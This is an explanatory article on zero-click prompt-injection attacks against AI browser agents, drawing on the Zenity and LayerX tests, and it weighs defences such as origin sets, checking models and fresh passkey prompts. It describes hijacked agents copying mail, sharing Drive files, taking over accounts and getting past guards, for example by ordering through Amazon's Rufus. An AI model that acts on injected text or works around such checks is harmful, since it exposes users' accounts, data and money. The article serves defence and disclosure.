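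How easily this works depends on the browser. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven agentic browsers, whose designs varied widely, and found that in the least restrictive ones, a website that succeeds with a prompt injection can use the agent to steal content from other origins.

### The browser tests of June and August 2026

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated attacks on five products. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, and that the victim didn't have to click anything. The victim only had to give the agent an ordinary task that led it to the attacker's text.

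LayerX, another security company, published a test of six browser agents in June. Its researchers built a puzzle page that rewarded wrong answers. Once the agents had accepted that the game's rules differed from real-world rules, the page instructed them to fetch something from another page, which was the user's GitHub repository. All six copied login secrets from the repository and handed them over. The secrets were in a file LayerX had planted for the test, but the GitHub session was genuine and the attack used no fake login page.

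| Product | What Zenity's attacks did | Response to Zenity | Status of LayerX's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Copied Gmail messages, shared the user's Google Drive, took over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Anthropic closed the report as "informative" | Patch failed |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, placed an Amazon order | OpenAI acknowledged the risk but has no patch | Fixed |
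| Comet | Read local files, took over the 1Password vault, gained control of the computer | Perplexity blocked file access, and Zenity bypassed the fix twice | Closed or ignored |
| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account | Not specified | Not tested |
| Copilot in Edge | Corrupted a database | Not specified | Not tested |

The other three products LayerX covered were the Fellou, Genspark and Sigma browsers, whose makers didn't respond. The attack on the 1Password vault, described earlier, belongs to a family of attacks that Zenity (2026) first disclosed in March.

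The Claude attack started with a request to summarise recent emails. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that it also worked in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. To reach other accounts, the attackers started a sign-in or password reset at Slack, X and Claude, then took the confirmation codes from the hijacked Gmail session. Email recovery was again the weakness, but here the attackers didn't need a fake page to collect the codes. An account that accepted only passkeys and had no email recovery should have withstood that step, though the attackers would still have had the inbox.

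Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser the team had tested. Most of its defences were models or instructions that judged whether a page or action looked suspicious, and the researchers got past all of them. But Atlas's code also blocked the agent from pressing Amazon's final purchase button, and persuading the agent could not remove that block. The hijacked agent got around it by having Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, place the order.

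These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but neither Zenity nor LayerX reports how often they fail. Both companies sell security products, and Zenity announced $125 million in new funding during the conference week. LayerX submitted its findings to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, and Zenity reported its Claude and Atlas findings in December and January, so much of the testing took place well before publication. Zenity Labs says the weaknesses in Claude in Chrome persist, but gives no separate results for newer models.

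### Patched, or working as intended

Zenity says some vendors patched quickly while others treated the behaviour as intended. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports the same split and names the five companies Zenity told in advance (Anthropic, Perplexity, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), but doesn't say how each responded.

Some of the individual responses are public. Anthropic labelled one report "informative", a term the bug-reporting service HackerOne uses for reports that contain useful information but don't require an immediate fix. It ruled a second report, on the account takeovers, ineligible for its disclosure programme. That comes close to calling the behaviour intended, but Anthropic isn't quoted as saying so.

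OpenAI accepted that the attacks on Atlas exposed real risks. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attacks have no easy patch because they use the agent's core ability to read web content and act on it across signed-in sites. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI would shut Atlas down on 9 August, days after the conference, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) now carries a note that the browser has been deprecated. Closing Atlas removes its particular weaknesses, but other OpenAI agents still read untrusted pages while signed in to accounts.

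### Sessions that outlast the task

When a user signs in through the form in OpenAI's cloud browser, the session stays open in that browser. A user might sign in to a shop on Monday to check a delivery, then on Thursday ask the agent to compare insurance quotes on sites it has never visited. If the shop still accepts Monday's cookie, a prompt injection on one of those sites could send the agent back to the shop. OpenAI's phishing check would not necessarily help, because it runs when a site requests a sign-in, and the shop wouldn't request one. The user would also see no sign-in request that might make them question why the agent needs the account.

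The site sets how long its cookies last. Banks tend to end idle sessions quickly, while email and social media accounts often stay signed in for weeks. Signing out on a laptop may not end the session in the remote browser. The customer should sign out in the remote browser or use the site's option to end all sessions, if it has one.

A cloud browser does have the advantage of starting without the accounts that are already open in the user's own browser. Trail of Bits recommends a similar short-term fix, in which the agent's tools run in a separate browser with no access to the user's cookies or history, and the user has to sign in again there when a task needs an account. An injection can then reach only the accounts that the user has signed in to for the agent. These accumulate if the browser keeps its sign-ins. Discarding cookies after each task would prevent this but interrupt the user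 more often.

Trail of Bits also demonstrated the reverse attack, in which a malicious page made the agent open an emailed login link for the attacker's account. The link silently signed the user in to that account on a genuine site. Users who believed the account was their own might then enter private information there. The passkey for the user's real account offers no protection, since nobody tries to log in to it.

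### Access granted on the genuine site

An attacker can also ask the customer to grant access to the account. Many sites let users connect outside apps through OAuth, the standard described earlier for delegating access by token. The attacker registers an app with a harmless name and sends the customer a link to the real site's approval page. Because the address is correct, the customer's passkey or password manager works as intended, and the customer signs in. If the customer then clicks "Allow", the site issues a token to the attacker's app.

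An agent could make this easier. If the account is already signed in, the approval page may need only a click, and an injected instruction could present that click as a necessary step in the user's task. The token might let the attacker read mail or files from another computer long after the agent has finished. Changing the password may not cancel the token, so the user may have to remove the app in the account's settings.

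The Google Drive attack had a similar effect to an app approval, though neither Zenity's Claude write-up nor LayerX's test involved an approval of this kind. The attack gave the attacker's own Google account access to every file in the victim's Drive. Zenity Labs notes that this access survives password changes, the end of the session and a reset of the second factor. The attacker no longer needs the agent, the cookie or the password, because Google treats the attacker's account as one the owner chose to share with.

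User approval didn't prevent it. Claude's "ask before acting" mode had the user approve a plan that listed the sites it would use, and a plan that included Google Drive looked reasonable. The user agreed to let Claude use Drive without knowing that this would include giving away every file. A narrower prompt, asking whether to share 2,000 files with an unfamiliar address, would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

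### Limiting the sites an agent can use

Chrome's main structural defence against these attacks is Agent Origin Sets. In the design Parker described in December 2025, a gating function selects the sites relevant to each task and puts them in one of two sets. Gemini may read from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including a frame from another site inside a permitted page.

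Suppose the customer asks the agent to read reviews and then put boots in a cart at a particular shop. Chrome would make the review sites read-only and the shop read-writable. If a review contains instructions to open the customer's email, Chrome should refuse, because the email site is in neither set. A web address can also carry stolen data, so Chrome lets the model open addresses that the model wrote itself only if they are known and public.

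Once the sets are fixed, ordinary software can enforce them even if the agent has been misled. Deciding what belongs in them still takes judgement, and the model that checks whether each new site is relevant can be wrong.

The first version Chrome released tracked only the read-writable set, so it couldn't let an agent read a site without also letting it type there. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) said Google was tuning its agent defences based on real use. The most recent description, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), dated 4 August, says Chrome limits an agent to sites strictly relevant to its task. It doesn't mention separate sets for reading and writing, so it's unclear whether Chrome now enforces both.

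The sets also can't help when the attack and its target are on the same site. An agent that sorts an inbox and replies to messages needs read and write access to the email site. A malicious email can then contain instructions to forward other messages, which the agent can follow without accessing any new origin.

Chrome's separate checking model, the User Alignment Critic, is meant to catch some of these cases by vetoing actions that don't serve the user's request. It receives only a description of each action, such as its type and target. If the user asked for a summary, an attempt to forward mail should stand out. If the user asked the agent to forward an invoice, an injection that changes only the recipient may look much more plausible. After repeated vetoes, the main model can return control to the user.

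Zenity's researchers hijacked Gemini in Chrome, among other products. Notebookcheck reports that they quickly got past Gemini's block on access to software running on the user's own computer. It doesn't say whether the critic or the origin limits were active, so it isn't clear which of Chrome's layers failed.

### A stricter rule, and what it would cost

Trail of Bits proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents that doesn't require anyone to judge relevance. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, and the length of the list determines what the agent may do:

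| Origins in the conversation | Web requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The last rule is needed because software can't determine which site influenced the agent's next action once text from several sites has mixed. Under this policy, an agent that had read the customer's email could not then open the bank's site, which would stop the attack but also prevent the customer from paying the bill. An agent that had compared boots at two shops couldn't order from either. Web search returns text from many sites at once, so Trail of Bits would allow it only at the beginning of a conversation.

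Even this policy would allow some attacks within a single site. In the Instagram test, the malicious message and the contact list were both on Instagram, and the researchers note that the agent could send stolen data through Instagram's own chat.

CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that partly inspired Chrome's critic, tracks data and restricts where it can go. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. Each piece of data has labels recording its source and who may receive it, and software checks the labels before any tool runs. If an injected email tells the agent to send a confidential document to a stranger, the email tool doesn't run because the document's labels don't list the stranger. This could protect an inbox where limits on origins can't, if someone has written the right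 policies. Trail of Bits says CaMeL is still at the research stage.

### Tying the cookie to one machine

Device-bound session credentials limit how long a stolen cookie is useful. When the user logs in, the browser creates a key pair, keeps the private key in the computer's secure hardware and registers the public key with the site. The site issues cookies that expire quickly, and the browser must sign a challenge with the private key to get a new one. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires. Bawa announced that the feature had become generally available to Chrome users on Windows, though each site has to add support for it.

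Tying a session to a key on one computer doesn't help against a hijacked agent, because the agent makes its requests from the right machine with the right key. It also doesn't help after a successful relay attack, because the site then ties the session to the attacker's computer. The same would happen with the codes that Zenity took from Gmail, because they let the attackers open new sessions of their own.

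### Asking for the passkey again

A site can limit what an attacker can do with an open session by requiring a fresh passkey login for consequential actions, as Delitz suggests for access tokens. The bank might show the balance in an open session but require a new signature before sending money to a new payee. A hijacked agent in the customer's browser could fill in the transfer and trigger the prompt, but it would need the customer's fingerprint to complete the transfer, unless it had a software authenticator that approves every request.

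The Amazon order shows why the site is the best place for this check. Atlas's block applied to a button, but Rufus offered another way to buy the same goods. If Amazon had required a fresh passkey signature for any order to a new delivery address, the requirement would have applied whether Atlas, Rufus or the customer placed the order.

Confirmation by the agent's own software is weaker, because the software must first recognise that an action needs confirming. Berschadski says Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action, such as finalising a contract, submitting a financial transaction or sending a mass email. That is firmer than Parker's statement eight months earlier that the agent would "try to pause", but Berschadski doesn't explain what makes recognition more reliable now. Atlas's rule about confirming messages was an instruction to the model, and Zenity Labs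 got the model to treat the confirmation as already given.

Fresh authentication is also poorly suited to controlling what an agent reads. LayerX recommends that agents ask before they read data from a repository, a mailbox or a password manager. Users might tolerate one prompt per task, but they won't touch a sensor for every email, and reading is all an attacker needs to steal the contents of an inbox. Even with a prompt for each transfer, a customer who expects to pay a bill could approve the attacker's payment instead, unless the prompt shows the payee and amount, as in Secure Payment Confirmation, and the customer reads them.

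### Does it matter that nobody was phished?

These attacks arguably leave the protection against phishing intact. In NIST's terms, a passkey that signed only for the real bank has resisted phishing, and 1Password counts anything Claude does after signing in as an accepted risk. The difference between stealing a password and hijacking an agent matters in practice, because a stolen password can be used from anywhere until the owner changes it and tried on other sites, while a hijacker can do only what the open session allows and usually loses access when it ends.

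The objection is that the attacker often wanted the mail, the files or the money, and the password was just a way to get them. Zenity's results also weaken the claim that the damage ends with the session. The attackers used one Gmail session to gain lasting access to the victim's Drive and new logins at Slack and X. LayerX's agents handed over credentials that would work elsewhere.

Bargury and the vendors disagree less about the facts than their argument suggests. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities", which is close to what the vendors mean by intended functionality. OpenAI has said that some attacks on AI browsers are likely to persist (Nolan, 2025). Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, objects to building browsers this way at all, while the vendors think they can reduce the risk with further safeguards.

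For users, the second view is the better guide to which accounts an agent should be able to open. Stav Cohen, who leads AI security research at Zenity, advises people to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent, and therefore not to sign in to their main mailbox with an AI browser, according to Notebookcheck. This rules out one of the most popular uses of these products, but if the mailbox can reset other passwords, a hijacked agent can use it to get into other accounts. A passkey on the mailbox doesn't prevent this once the agent is signed in.
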